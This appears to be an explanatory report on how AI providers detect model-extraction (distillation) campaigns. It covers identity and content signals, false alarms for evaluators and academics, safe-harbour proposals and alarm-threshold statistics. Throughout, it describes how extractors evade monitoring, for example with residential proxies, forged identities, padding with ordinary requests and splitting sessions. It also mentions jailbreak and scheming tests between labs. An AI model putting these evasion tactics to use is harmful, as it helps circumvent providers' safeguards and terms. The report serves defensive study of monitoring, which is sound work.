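- correlations between network (IP) addresses
- request metadata, which is information that accompanies a request in addition to the prompt
- infrastructure, such as the servers and services that an operation uses
- in some cases, corroboration from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms

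Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans.

A match between an account and a lab's senior staff is much harder to explain innocently than a shared card. It also indicates that the operator trains large models, which makes extraction more plausible than it would be if the operator were a hotel. But Anthropic's disclosure doesn't include the metadata, so outsiders can't check the basis for its "high confidence". According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US agencies' later accusations as lacking factual and legal grounds.

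Links also make the content signals more useful. When Khilar started with 30% of a simulated campaign's accounts already identified, he could find 96–100% of all its accounts by looking for others whose questions shifted in the same direction. (He knew the campaign's size and set the alarm threshold with the answers in hand, so a real provider would do worse.)

### False identity or location

A provider can check whether the company on the account exists, whether the card belongs to the customer and whether the connection comes from where it appears to. The accounts in Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through other people's home connections. Extractors need to hide their identity and location because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and because a banned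 operator has to return under a new name.

Some of these tools are ordinary on their own, unlike forged identity documents or stolen cards. Businesses use virtual cards to control spending, and employees connect through VPNs, which can make a user in Lisbon appear to be in London.

Even a forged ID doesn't prove extraction. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, describes intermediaries who make fake IDs so that people in China can open accounts. If the fakes fail, they recruit people in low-income countries to complete the identity checks in person. Their customers include AI companies, but also professors, students, developers and hobbyists, who are breaking the provider's access rules but may only want help with a thesis. Anthropic also found a bird-flu researcher who reached Claude through rented US servers, using a private email service and an automatically generated username.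 Anthropic had biosafety concerns about the research, but the researcher wasn't copying the model.

When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the account's name, card and address are all genuine, and a provider that bans the account punishes the victim.

### Why concealment counts for more than content

The content signals show what someone is collecting, while the identity signals show whether accounts belong together and whether their operator is hiding. A signal of either kind is useful only to the extent that it appears more often among extractors than among honest customers.

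Suppose that 95% of extraction accounts use a template, compared with 80% of honest accounts that run batch jobs. Finding a template then multiplies the odds of extraction by 95/80, or about 1.2. Suppose also that 50% of extraction accounts have provably false registration details, compared with 0.5% of honest accounts. Finding false details multiplies the odds by 50/0.5, or 100. These percentages are invented, and no provider has published real ones, but false details would still be much stronger evidence than a template even if the percentages changed a lot.

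Several accounts of what makes distillation wrong also mention concealment. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, who praised legitimate distillation and condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The Frontier Model Forum notes that adversarial distillation often involves "covert or indirect access". *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes the two by the intent to extract a model's abilities in violation of the terms of service. Providers can't observe that intent in a prompt, but a false name can be evidence of it, since customers who believe their use is permitted rarely need one.

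The questions in Moonshot's relay were genuine, so the fraudulent accounts were a better lead than the prompts. Most of these accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan.

Identity signals miss extractors who don't hide, though. A start-up might train a rival chatbot on Claude's answers under its own name, paying with its own card, because nobody there has read the terms. Its account details would all be true, so only content signals would give the provider a reason to ask what it was doing.

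Extraction campaigns try to defeat both kinds of signal. Some mix their requests with unrelated customers' traffic. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes central systems that route requests across providers, clouds and resellers according to availability and quotas. It also describes operators who remove identifying information.

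Extractors can disguise the content of their questions, but this makes a campaign less productive. When Khilar replaced half of each simulated campaign's questions with natural ones from real users, his student model's improvement in maths fell by 24% to 48%, because the model learned nothing from the natural questions. New names and cards cost money but don't make the training data worse. Content signals are therefore worth watching even though extractors can avoid them. Relays are the exception, since their customers supply questions that are both natural and useful.

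### Honest customers who look concealed

Honest customers have little reason to use false names, but many have complicated arrangements that look suspicious from outside. A marketing agency, for example, might open a separate account for each of its 30 clients to keep their bills apart. A detector would find 30 accounts that appear to belong to unrelated companies but share a payment card, an office network address and a prompt template in which only the brand name changes.

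Contractors can cause a mismatch between where an account's requests come from and its billing address. A Chicago company, for example, may hire programmers in Manila and Kraków who all use its key, so its requests arrive from three countries. A stolen key produces roughly the same pattern. The company can settle the matter by naming the contractors.

Resellers are harder to classify, because hiding users from the provider can be part of the service. The agencies write that third-party aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection, automatically obscure information about their users. A hospital that buys through an aggregator may value this privacy or may not know about it. But MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to it, and Anthropic believes the reseller's purpose was to harvest the exchanges. The two services might look similar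 to the provider. An honest reseller should be able to say who owns it, show that the provider has approved its business and identify a customer whose traffic causes concern.

Subsidiaries with different legal names often share a card, a network and a software team, and a public company register usually shows the connection. Under Anthropic's rules, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent is ineligible even if all its documents are genuine. Some Chinese-owned subsidiaries may leave the parent's name off the form because they know the rule, and others because they didn't think the form required it. The omission is relevant to eligibility, but it is very weak evidence that the company is training a model.

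In most of these cases the accounts are linked but their details are true, which suggests treating links and false details differently. A shared card is a reason to ask how the accounts are related, and many honest customers can answer in one email. A stolen card or an invented company is serious evidence by itself, but the provider still needs the content of the requests to tell an extractor from a student in Shanghai.

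The public documents offer limited help with this distinction. The Frontier Model Forum wants to address extraction without impeding legitimate research and development, and Anthropic wants countermeasures that don't make Claude worse for legitimate customers. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about changes to model answers that they would conceal from suspected extractors. A provider can follow that advice only if it can already tell these groups apart. SecureWorld also notes that rules based on behaviour can mistake large enterprise customers and benchmarking projects for extractors, or extractors for them.

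### A nightly batch job scored on every signal

Suppose an insurance group has subsidiaries in Denmark, Sweden and Norway, each with its own account. At one o'clock every morning, a program sends 20,000 claim documents through each account. It prompts the model to explain its reasoning step by step and then assign each claim to one of 40 categories. Auditors read a sample of the explanations. The parent company pays for all three accounts with one card, and all the requests come from one network address.

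The table compares this invented job with what Anthropic has published about Alibaba's campaign.

| Signal | The insurer's nightly job | Does it raise a flag? | Alibaba's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 20,000 requests per account per day | Yes | About 860 per account per day at its peak |
| Repeated template | The same prompt for every document | Yes | The same added prompt in every request |
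| Concentration on valuable skills | One task, classifying claims | Partly | Agentic tasks, software engineering, kernel development |
| Systematic coverage | Every claim once, in all 40 categories | Yes | Not reported |
| Step-by-step reasoning | In every request | Yes | In every request |
| Fast switch to a new model | Three weeks, after testing | No | Speed not reported |
| Synchronised timing | All three accounts start at 1 a.m. | Yes | Traffic moved to a second pool after a ban |
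| Shared payment or network details | One card, one network address | Yes | Shared proxy services |
| False identity or location | None; all three companies are registered | No | Fraudulent accounts, disposable emails, residential proxies |

The insurer triggers six signals and partly triggers a seventh, so a system that simply added them up would rank it near the top. The insurer's volume per account is about 23 times Alibaba's peak average. Both sets of prompts also ask for written reasoning before the answer.

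But five of the six flags follow from just two facts. The volume, template and coverage arise because a program applies one prompt to every document, and the synchronised timing and the shared card and network address arise because one group runs all three accounts. Multiplying the odds for each signal, as in the template example above, would therefore count the same facts several times. Once the reviewer has confirmed in a company register that the three insurers have the same parent, only the request for reasoning is left to explain, and the auditors account for that.

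The insurer's verified identity and its obvious need to sort claims are better reasons to leave it alone than the realistic details in the claims. Xiaomi replayed real conversations from its own users through Claude to make training data, so a prompt full of genuine names and dates may still be part of an extraction campaign.

If the requests stayed the same but the three accounts were registered to companies that don't exist, using strangers' payment cards, eight of the nine rows would barely change. The reviewer should reach a very different view, though, because an insurer sorting its own claims has no reason to invent three companies.

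None of this shows what the real insurer does with the answers. If it trained a claims classifier on them, which Anthropic's policy may forbid, its requests would look the same.

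## Evaluation teams and academic researchers

Evaluation teams and academic researchers are legitimate customers, but their traffic can look even more like extraction than a nightly batch job does. The insurer in the last example uses every answer to sort a claim, so a reviewer can see why it pays for the answers. An evaluation team pays for answers to questions it can often answer already, and keeps all the responses. Academic researchers may do the same on subjects unrelated to any business.

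### Why an evaluation run is the closest match

An evaluation run sends a fixed set of questions, most of them hard, because questions that every good model gets right don't show which model is better. Models can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so a team may ask every question several times and average the scores. It stores the answers so that someone can later check the scoring or compare them with a newer model's answers. A test of 2,000 questions, asked eight times each under five versions of a prompt, comes to 80,000 requests, more than half of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

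An extractor has its own reasons to send the same kinds of requests as an evaluation team. Hard questions produce answers that its student model couldn't have written. Asking each question several times lets it keep only the attempts that reach the right result, which are easy to identify with the answer keys that come with public test sets. Extractors also target mathematics, coding and tool use, the subjects people mostly test models on.

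Evaluation and extraction traffic differ more over a longer period. An evaluation team wants to ask each new model the same questions so that the scores are comparable, while a training set gains more from new questions. After six runs of 80,000 requests each, an evaluation team may have sent 480,000 requests but only 2,000 distinct questions. A provider can count the distinct questions and check whether they come from a public test. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has separate training and test parts, and someone collecting training data would more naturally use the training part.

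Neither check is conclusive. Some teams write new questions for every run because models may have seen the public ones during training, and a small extraction campaign may need only a few thousand questions. The anonymous company in Cornelißen's account said it had been running regression benchmarks, which are among the most repetitive kinds of evaluation.

### How often honest test runs set off Khilar's monitor

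Khilar measured how closely the two kinds of traffic match. He used WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each internet address in it as an account. His monitor examines one week of traffic at a time, in four steps:

1. Convert each question into a point in a mathematical space where similar questions lie close together, and summarise each account's points as a "fingerprint".
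2. Compare the fingerprints with traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a popular topic doesn't count as unusual.
3. Pick out the group of accounts whose fingerprints differ from normal in the same direction.
4. Score that group, and raise an alarm if the score is higher than in almost all past weeks.

His main detector, the two-scale test, scores a group by how tightly its questions cluster at two levels of detail:

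score = log(clustering by broad topic) − log(clustering by near-identical wording)

Unrelated questions have a clustering value of 1 at both levels. Suppose a group scores 60 for broad topic and 2 for wording, because its accounts ask many different maths questions. Its score is log(60/2), or about 3.4. A class of students pasting in the same homework problem might score 60 and 40, which gives only 0.4. (These values are invented.)

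Simulated honest groups working through GSM8K set off this detector in 79–80% of weeks. Khilar had used those weeks to develop the monitor, so the results might overstate how well it works. He therefore froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often each of his detectors fired in those 17 weeks.

| Detector | Maths distillation campaign | Honest test run, 10 accounts | Honest test run, 3 accounts |
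|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale test | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Hollowed selection | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Topic-volume scan | 61% | 46% | 46% |

Hollowed selection ignores how far each account departs from normal and uses only the direction. Khilar designed it to catch extractors who pad their traffic with ordinary questions. It responds to many accounts departing in the same direction, which explains why it flagged runs with three honest accounts much less often than runs with ten. An evaluation team could lower its chance of a false flag by using fewer accounts, but multi-outlier selection, which scores several groups instead of one, still flagged 93% of the three-account runs.

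The repetition typical of evaluation wouldn't make the two-scale test much less likely to flag the traffic either. When Khilar repeated questions word for word within a distillation campaign, the test's detection rate fell only from 79% to 73%. Using four rephrasings of each problem reduced it from 88% to 80%.

The breadth of the subject did matter. Honest runs of MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark covering dozens of subjects, set off the two-scale test in only 2–7% of weeks. Distillation campaigns built from Alpaca, a broad set of instructions, set it off in about 1%. A team testing mathematics would therefore attract far more suspicion than a rival extracting general knowledge. In Khilar's words, "a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looks like a distiller".

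### Why a better detector of questions would not help

Khilar also proves a limit on every detector when honest and dishonest groups send statistically identical traffic. Let α (alpha) be the share of campaign-free weeks in which the provider will tolerate a false alarm. Let π (pi) be the share of campaign-free weeks in which a legitimate group appears whose questions follow the same pattern as the campaign's, independently of the other traffic. The detector's power, the share of campaign weeks in which it fires, is at most α/π.

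A week that contains the campaign looks just like an ordinary week that contains the matching legitimate group, so the detector must fire equally often in both.

Suppose a provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, or 10 weeks in 1,000. An evaluation team runs a matching test in 200 of those 1,000 weeks, so π is 20%. Even if all ten false alarms fell in the team's weeks, the detector would fire in only 5% of them, so it can catch the matching campaign at most 5% of the time. To catch it half the time, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 10% of weeks.

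At a large provider, somebody probably runs a maths test every week. If so, π is close to 1 and the limit is close to 1%, which the provider could also achieve by raising alarms at random.

This is consistent with the high detection rates in the table, because Khilar measured false alarms without his test runs, which he added separately. If runs like his had occurred in a fifth of ordinary weeks, the two-scale test would have raised false alarms in at least 17% of weeks. With a threshold high enough to prevent those alarms, the test would also have missed the maths campaign.

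The limit applies only to the information a detector receives. Khilar's monitor receives only the questions, so it can't use a verified company name or a published test plan to tell two groups apart. Khilar concludes that a lasting defence needs some feature in which campaigns and honest groups really differ.

### Slowing accounts down at random

One way to look for such a feature is to interfere with the traffic. Khilar's test slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks to see whether other accounts take over its work. He simulated a coin toss each week for twelve weeks, with heads meaning a slow week. This allows 4,094 possible schedules, leaving out the two in which every week or no week is slow. Ordinary traffic would closely match the schedule the coin produced only by chance, so a close match is good evidence that the accounts share an operator.

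Campaigns that didn't move their work to other accounts lost 40% of their output. The honest team that the test flagged in 82–98% of runs had 20 accounts, half of them under suspicion. The team used automatic failover, which sends a request through another account when the first is too slow. Evaluation software needs something like this because an evaluation with missing answers can't be scored fairly.

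The method also takes three months. At the accuracy Khilar measured in populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts, each detection would slow down roughly 16 to 42 legitimate accounts.

In his second experiment, the model ended each answer with one of four equivalent suggested follow-up questions, chosen at random. If an account later asked a question suggested only to a different account, the two accounts were probably sharing answers. When the campaign used 10% of the suggestions, the provider caught it within four weeks in 62% of runs, but it never caught campaigns that used a fixed list of prompts. It also flagged honest teams that shared answers exactly as often as it flagged the campaign. Both experiments detect teamwork, which evaluation teams and extractors have in common.

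### How far the results carry over

WildChat contains consumer chat, while evaluation teams and extractors mostly use APIs. An IP address is also a poor substitute for an account, since an office may share one and a single person may use several. In the 17 later weeks, each monitored group had only 64 to 252 accounts. Simulated attackers made up 14% to 50% of a group across the study, whereas 50 attackers among 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that was both reliable and sensitive when the share of attackers was 2.5% or less.

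Evaluation teams could face more or fewer false alarms in real API traffic than in these results. API traffic probably contains many more test runs than consumer chat does, which would mean more false alarms. But if maths tests are routine at a provider, they are part of the past traffic that the monitor treats as normal. The monitor would then be less likely to flag either legitimate test runs or maths extraction.

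The choice of test data can make a detector look much better than it is. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, 2026) reports a false alarm rate of only 0.3% for a method that compares whole batches of questions with past traffic. When Khilar ran a version of this method on WildChat with a target of 1%, it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks. To learn how a detector treats evaluation teams, a provider has to include real evaluation runs in the test data.

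Khilar's percentages are therefore unlikely to hold at any particular provider, but the α/π limit doesn't depend on WildChat. He also reports that 74 of the 184 predictions he wrote down beforehand failed, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

### When Anthropic cut off OpenAI

The best-known dispute over evaluation was between Anthropic and OpenAI, who knew each other's identity. On August 1, 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's access to the Claude API. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* summarises the original report in WIRED. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation.

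Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements were about different activities. In *Claude API Controversy*, Crouse (2025) quotes Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty as saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the GPT-5 launch, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, answered that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems". Both statements could be true, because a company can test Claude against its own model and also have Claude write some of that model's software. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product. Neither spokesperson mentioned training a model on Claude's answers, so this wasn't a public accusation of extraction.

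Nulty also promised an exception, saying that Anthropic would "continue to ensure OpenAI has API access" for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as is standard in the industry (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude*). But The Decoder reported that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

The exception is reasonable but hard to apply, because companies evaluate rival models partly to improve their own. If OpenAI's engineers find that Claude fixes a certain type of bug more reliably, they will presumably work on that weakness in their own model. Anthropic says it allows the use of Claude for a published comparison but not for the development of GPT-5, and the same 5,000 coding questions could serve either purpose.

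That same summer, the two companies were testing each other's models by agreement. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions and whether it hallucinated, schemed or could be jailbroken (made to ignore its safety rules). The companies used ordinary developer APIs with some safety filters relaxed, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* recounts that Anthropic later revoked a different OpenAI team's access, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called unrelated to the joint tests. That team lost its access over work that also included safety comparisons, so a reviewer would have needed to know about the agreement to treat the two groups differently.

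Commercial rivalry may influence these decisions too. In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most Claude access from Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing capacity, but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". That position is understandable for a business, but it means an evaluator who works for a rival depends on a competitor's goodwill for access.

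### Academic studies that need many answers

Academics need large samples for ordinary statistical reasons. A sociologist testing whether a model rates job applicants differently according to their names might combine 500 names with 40 CVs and repeat each request ten times. That makes 200,000 requests, more than DeepSeek's campaign used, and the sociologist may send them all in a weekend. The requests all come from one template, in which little changes but the name and the CV.

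A study's topic can also look suspicious. Anthropic saw DeepSeek ask Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those topics. A political scientist who studies censorship by chatbots would send thousands of questions about the same people, and might ask for softened versions to use as a comparison.

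Safety researchers are even harder to recognise, because they try to make models misbehave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that leading AI companies' terms prohibited much of this work, including jailbreak tests. Researchers could avoid the problem by studying open-weight models on their own computers, and some studies need the deeper access this gives. But they prefer to test the systems that millions of people already use, because a flaw there can do harm immediately.

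Other scientists need the published answers to check a study, but anyone else can train on them, and the contracts are unclear about whether a customer may release such a dataset. Khilar's experiments show how useful public data can be. Without querying a live model, he trained a small student model on 3,000 maths questions and answers from MetaMathQA, a public dataset of machine-generated problems, and raised its GSM8K score by 10.4 percentage points, from 3.5%. Training on 3,000 WildChat exchanges with real ChatGPT replies, half of them about maths, raised the score by only 2.2 points, or about nine more problems out of 400.

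Watching API traffic won't stop someone from training another model on outputs a researcher has published, because that person may never open an account. The provider can ask researchers what they will publish and under what licence. Researchers studying bias could release the model's ratings without the reasoning behind them, which would let others check the statistics and give a rival little to train on. Researchers studying the reasoning itself can't withhold it in this way.

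### Research-access programmes

Several companies give researchers free or subsidised access, and learn who they are in the process. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for twelve months, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. At one cent per request, the credit would pay for 100,000 requests, nearly as many as in the one extraction campaign that Google has made public. OpenAI checks that applicants and their institutions are genuine, partly to prevent fraud.

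The programme is slow. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants then wait about four to six weeks for their credit. Somebody who just misses the March review may have to wait until July to start, when the model they wanted to test may no longer be the newest. Researchers who change universities can't take their credit with them.

The credit does not protect an account from a ban. OpenAI says its Usage Policy still applies to researchers, and that those who think they lost access because of their work can appeal through the help centre. But acceptance into the programme should help a reviewer, who can compare the account's traffic with the approved proposal.

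OpenAI's newer programme is far larger. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that it will run through 2027 and each academic can invite four collaborators from the same institution, so as many as 500,000 people could take part. But R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* distinguishes it from the older programme, the one that provides API credit. A sociologist with 200,000 requests to send would probably still need the API. Anthropic's *AI for Science program* offers free API credit, but it focuses particularly on biology and the life sciences, so it may not include the sociologist.

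In February, Anthropic announced stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited all three. It didn't explain the new checks or say how many genuine applicants they had turned away. Extractors probably use these routes because the accounts may be cheap and a research project gives them a ready excuse for strange traffic.

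Stricter identity checks are a reasonable response to false identities, but they are hardest on people without standard credentials. A professor at a well-known university can prove her position with an email address and a staff page, but a two-person start-up or a student at a small college has less evidence to offer and may be hard to distinguish from an invented one.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

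Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies could provide the technical one by letting trusted universities or nonprofits authorise accounts, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent way to regain access.

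The co-authors had grounds for concern. One of them, Reid Southen, investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. He told VentureBeat (*Experts call for legal safe harbor*) that Midjourney had banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting results. According to the 2025 paper *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, developers have targeted AI researchers over their work, and some researchers have had to redact findings.

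The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* pairs the companies' commitments to protect researchers with duties for the researchers, who would have to preserve privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, arguing that Congress encouraged protection for security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

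*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that companies publish explicit permission for testing and promise not to retaliate, which they can do without waiting for a law. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, released a standard text for this purpose (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over research into their systems. OpenAI selects the members of its own testing network and decides what they work on, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

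These proposals focus more on testing for flaws than on extraction. A promise to protect people who look for jailbreaks wouldn't clearly cover the sociologist and her 200,000 requests, because she isn't looking for a security hole. An extractor with a forged university letter could also exploit a blanket exemption from suspension. *Frontier AI Auditing* avoids the worst of this abuse by making protection conditional, so a researcher might have to show afterwards that the work followed the rules. Checking afterwards works better for flaw reports than for suspected extraction, because by then the user already has the answers. A provider could reduce the risk by pausing the account while it checks.

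### Registering research accounts in advance

Alternatively, a research group could tell the provider in advance which accounts it will use, how many requests it will send and when, and what it will do with the answers. The provider could then leave that traffic out of its monitoring unless the traffic departed from the plan. If a group registered 16,000 requests from a fixed test but sent 400,000 new questions, the provider would have a specific reason to ask about them.

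Registration also raises the α/π limit. In the earlier example, matching test runs appeared in 20% of weeks and the detector could catch at most 5% of matching campaigns. If enough teams registered to reduce unregistered runs to 5% of weeks, the limit would rise to 20% without changing the detector or the false-alarm rate.

Registration seriously threatens independence, though. A provider that knows which accounts belong to testers could give them a better model, relax a filter or fix the tested weakness before the results appear. Even if it did none of this, readers couldn't be sure that the results reflected what ordinary customers get. Researchers would also be alerting a company to criticism they hadn't yet published. Somebody also has to decide who may register, and Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps people get into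 its programmes. Their evidence is informal discussion among colleagues, which can't establish how common favouritism is, but it suggests that some researchers wouldn't trust a list kept by the provider.

A university or nonprofit could keep the list instead, which would extend Longpre and colleagues' idea of letting such bodies authorise accounts. The researcher would deposit the plan and the question set there before starting. The provider would learn of them only if it flagged the account and asked, so it couldn't prepare for the test. This works only if the provider asks before it suspends anyone, because an evaluation that stops halfway may have to start again. The arrangement doesn't work for tests that need the provider's help, such as those run with relaxed safety filters.

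Unaffiliated researchers would still need a way to get on the list. OpenAI's credit programme requires an active affiliation with a research organisation or a nonprofit. Khilar, who describes himself as an independent researcher, wouldn't meet that condition, although his study is among the most useful on how monitoring affects evaluators. The body that keeps the list could accept a public test plan and earlier published code instead of an affiliation, but somebody would have to pay for the extra work of checking them.

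Even in a good registration system, being registered should count in a researcher's favour more than being unregistered counts against anyone. Suppose 30% of honest evaluation teams register and 2% of extractors do so under false pretences. A registration then divides the odds of extraction by 15. A missing registration multiplies them by just 1.4, because 98% of extractors and 70% of honest teams are unregistered, so it is hardly stronger evidence than a repeated prompt template. If extractors learn to forge registrations and 15% of them succeed, a registration only halves the odds.

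## Setting an alarm threshold

Most detectors give each request or account a score, and the provider chooses how high the score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more extractors but also flags more honest customers. Because extractors are rare, even a detector that flags only one honest account in a thousand can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### A thousand false alarms from a 0.1% error rate

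Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 500 of them are being used for model extraction. Its detector catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- True alarms: 500 × 0.9 = 450
- False alarms: 999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 450 / 1,450 ≈ 31%

Honest customers trigger more than two-thirds of the alarms. If the provider could cut the false-positive rate to 0.01% and still catch 90% of the extractors, there would be about 100 false alarms, and precision would rise to 82%.

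The general formula, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, is:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, precision depends mostly on how f compares with b. In the example, f is 0.1% and b is 0.05%, so false alarms outnumber true ones about two to one. Catching more extractors barely helps, since even catching all 500 would raise precision to only 33%.

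A stricter threshold usually misses more extractors, though. If lowering the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% also halved the detection rate to 45%, the provider would have 225 true alarms and 100 false ones. Precision would be 69%, but 275 extractors would go unnoticed instead of 50. At half an hour per alarm, one reviewer would need about four working weeks to check the 325 alarms, compared with about 18 weeks for 1,450 alarms at the looser threshold.

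A provider also has to guess the base rate. Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind its February campaigns, but that is a number of extractors without a total number of accounts to divide it by, and they may not all have been active at once. The guess matters a lot:

| Extractors per million accounts | Precision at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 31% |
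| 500 | 31% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 82% | 98% |

The base rate also changes over time. If a wave of bans reduces the number of extractors from 500 to 50, precision at the same threshold falls from 31% to 4%, even though the detector is no worse. A reviewer used to finding an extractor behind about one in three alarms would now find one behind about one in 23.

An alarm with 31% precision is still useful because it raises the probability of extraction from 0.05% to 31%, which justifies a closer look at the account. In the earlier invented example, provably false registration details multiplied the odds of extraction by 100. Finding false details would raise a flagged account's probability to about 98%, while finding true ones would lower it to about 18%. The two signals can be combined this way because a prompt-based detector and a check of company registers tend to make different errors.

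Checking the same accounts repeatedly produces more false alarms. If the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to each weekly check, and errors in different weeks are independent, about 5% of honest accounts, or roughly 50,000 customers, will get at least one false alarm in a year.

### Why heavy users collect the most flags

Many detectors classify single requests, but providers ban whole accounts. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, an honest customer who sends 100,000 requests (one full Claude batch) should expect 100 false flags, while someone who sends 50 will probably get none.

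Suppose the provider reviews every account with ten or more flags. An honest customer who sends 20,000 requests can expect 20 flags and will almost certainly be reviewed. The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about 56 requests each over ten days. Even if the detector flagged a tenth of those requests, the average account would collect five or six flags and escape review.

The provider can fix this by dividing flags by requests. Suppose an extractor's account sends 690 requests, the average in Anthropic's February disclosure, and the detector flags 20% of them. The account then has 138 flags, not many more than the honest customer's 100, but its flag rate is 20% compared with the customer's 0.1%.

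The share of requests flagged is unreliable for small accounts, because one false flag in ten requests is 10%. It is better to base the threshold on how likely an honest account of the same size would be to collect that many flags by chance. Among a million honest accounts that send 50 requests each, about 1,200 would get two or more false flags, but only about 20 would get three or more. For an account with 100,000 requests, a threshold as strict as three flags in 50 requests would be roughly 145 flags.

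Dividing by volume also makes extraction easier to hide. An operator that adds nine ordinary requests to every useful one would lower its share of flagged requests from 20% to about 2%. It would pay for ten times as many requests, but some operators might accept that.

Some detectors build volume into the score itself. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, propose a defence that leads suspected extractors towards obscure facts with little training value, such as obsolete medical theories. Their system scores each question by adding four parts:

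- 0.20 for every question
- 0.15 if the question has at least eight tokens
- 0.15 if it contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which"
- up to 0.35 for volume, calculated as 0.7 × (questions so far in the session) / (the extractor's assumed budget)

If the total exceeds 0.6, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of the obscure facts to its answer. Dai and Dong test budgets of 100 to 2,000 questions. With a budget of 2,000, a question of ordinary length with none of the listed words crosses the threshold from about the 715th question in the session onward, or from about the 286th if it contains one of the words. With a budget of 100, even a question with none of the words crosses it from about the 36th.

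Anyone who asks enough questions in one session becomes a suspect, whatever the questions are about. Dai and Dong represent ordinary users with test questions from medical, financial and legal benchmarks, including 1,273 from MedQA, a medical exam set. If a hospital's evaluation team sent all the MedQA questions in one session, with the budget set to 2,000, it would get altered answers to more than 500 of them. An extra sentence in an answer does much less harm than a ban, but it could spoil a comparison between two models. Dai and Dong acknowledge that an extractor can delay the flag by splitting its questions across sessions. An honest team has no reason to think of doing so.

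### Errors that come in clumps

The figure of 100 false flags per 100,000 requests is an average. If the detector's errors were independent, nearly every honest customer sending that many requests would get between 70 and 130. But a batch job reuses one template, so if the detector wrongly flags one of its requests, it will probably wrongly flag others.

In the most extreme case, one heavy customer in 1,000 has a template that sets off the detector on every request, and the other 999 have templates that never do. The false-positive rate is still 0.1% per request, but that one customer gets all 100,000 flags.

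Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, r, which measures how strongly an error on one request predicts an error on another from the same customer. For n requests and a false-positive rate f:

variance of the number of false flags = n × f × (1 − f) × [1 + (n − 1) × r]

With 100,000 requests and r = 0, the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is about 10 flags. With r = 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, it is about 316 flags. Some honest customers would then get several hundred flags, and many would get hardly any.

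When a detector's errors are correlated, most heavy users get fewer flags than the average suggests, but the few whose template it misreads are flagged on nearly every request. Dividing flags by volume doesn't protect those customers, because their flag rate may be higher than an extractor's. Collecting more data doesn't help either, since the hundred-thousandth flag on a template adds almost no evidence beyond the first. A reviewer should treat all the flags on a template as one piece of evidence and read the template.

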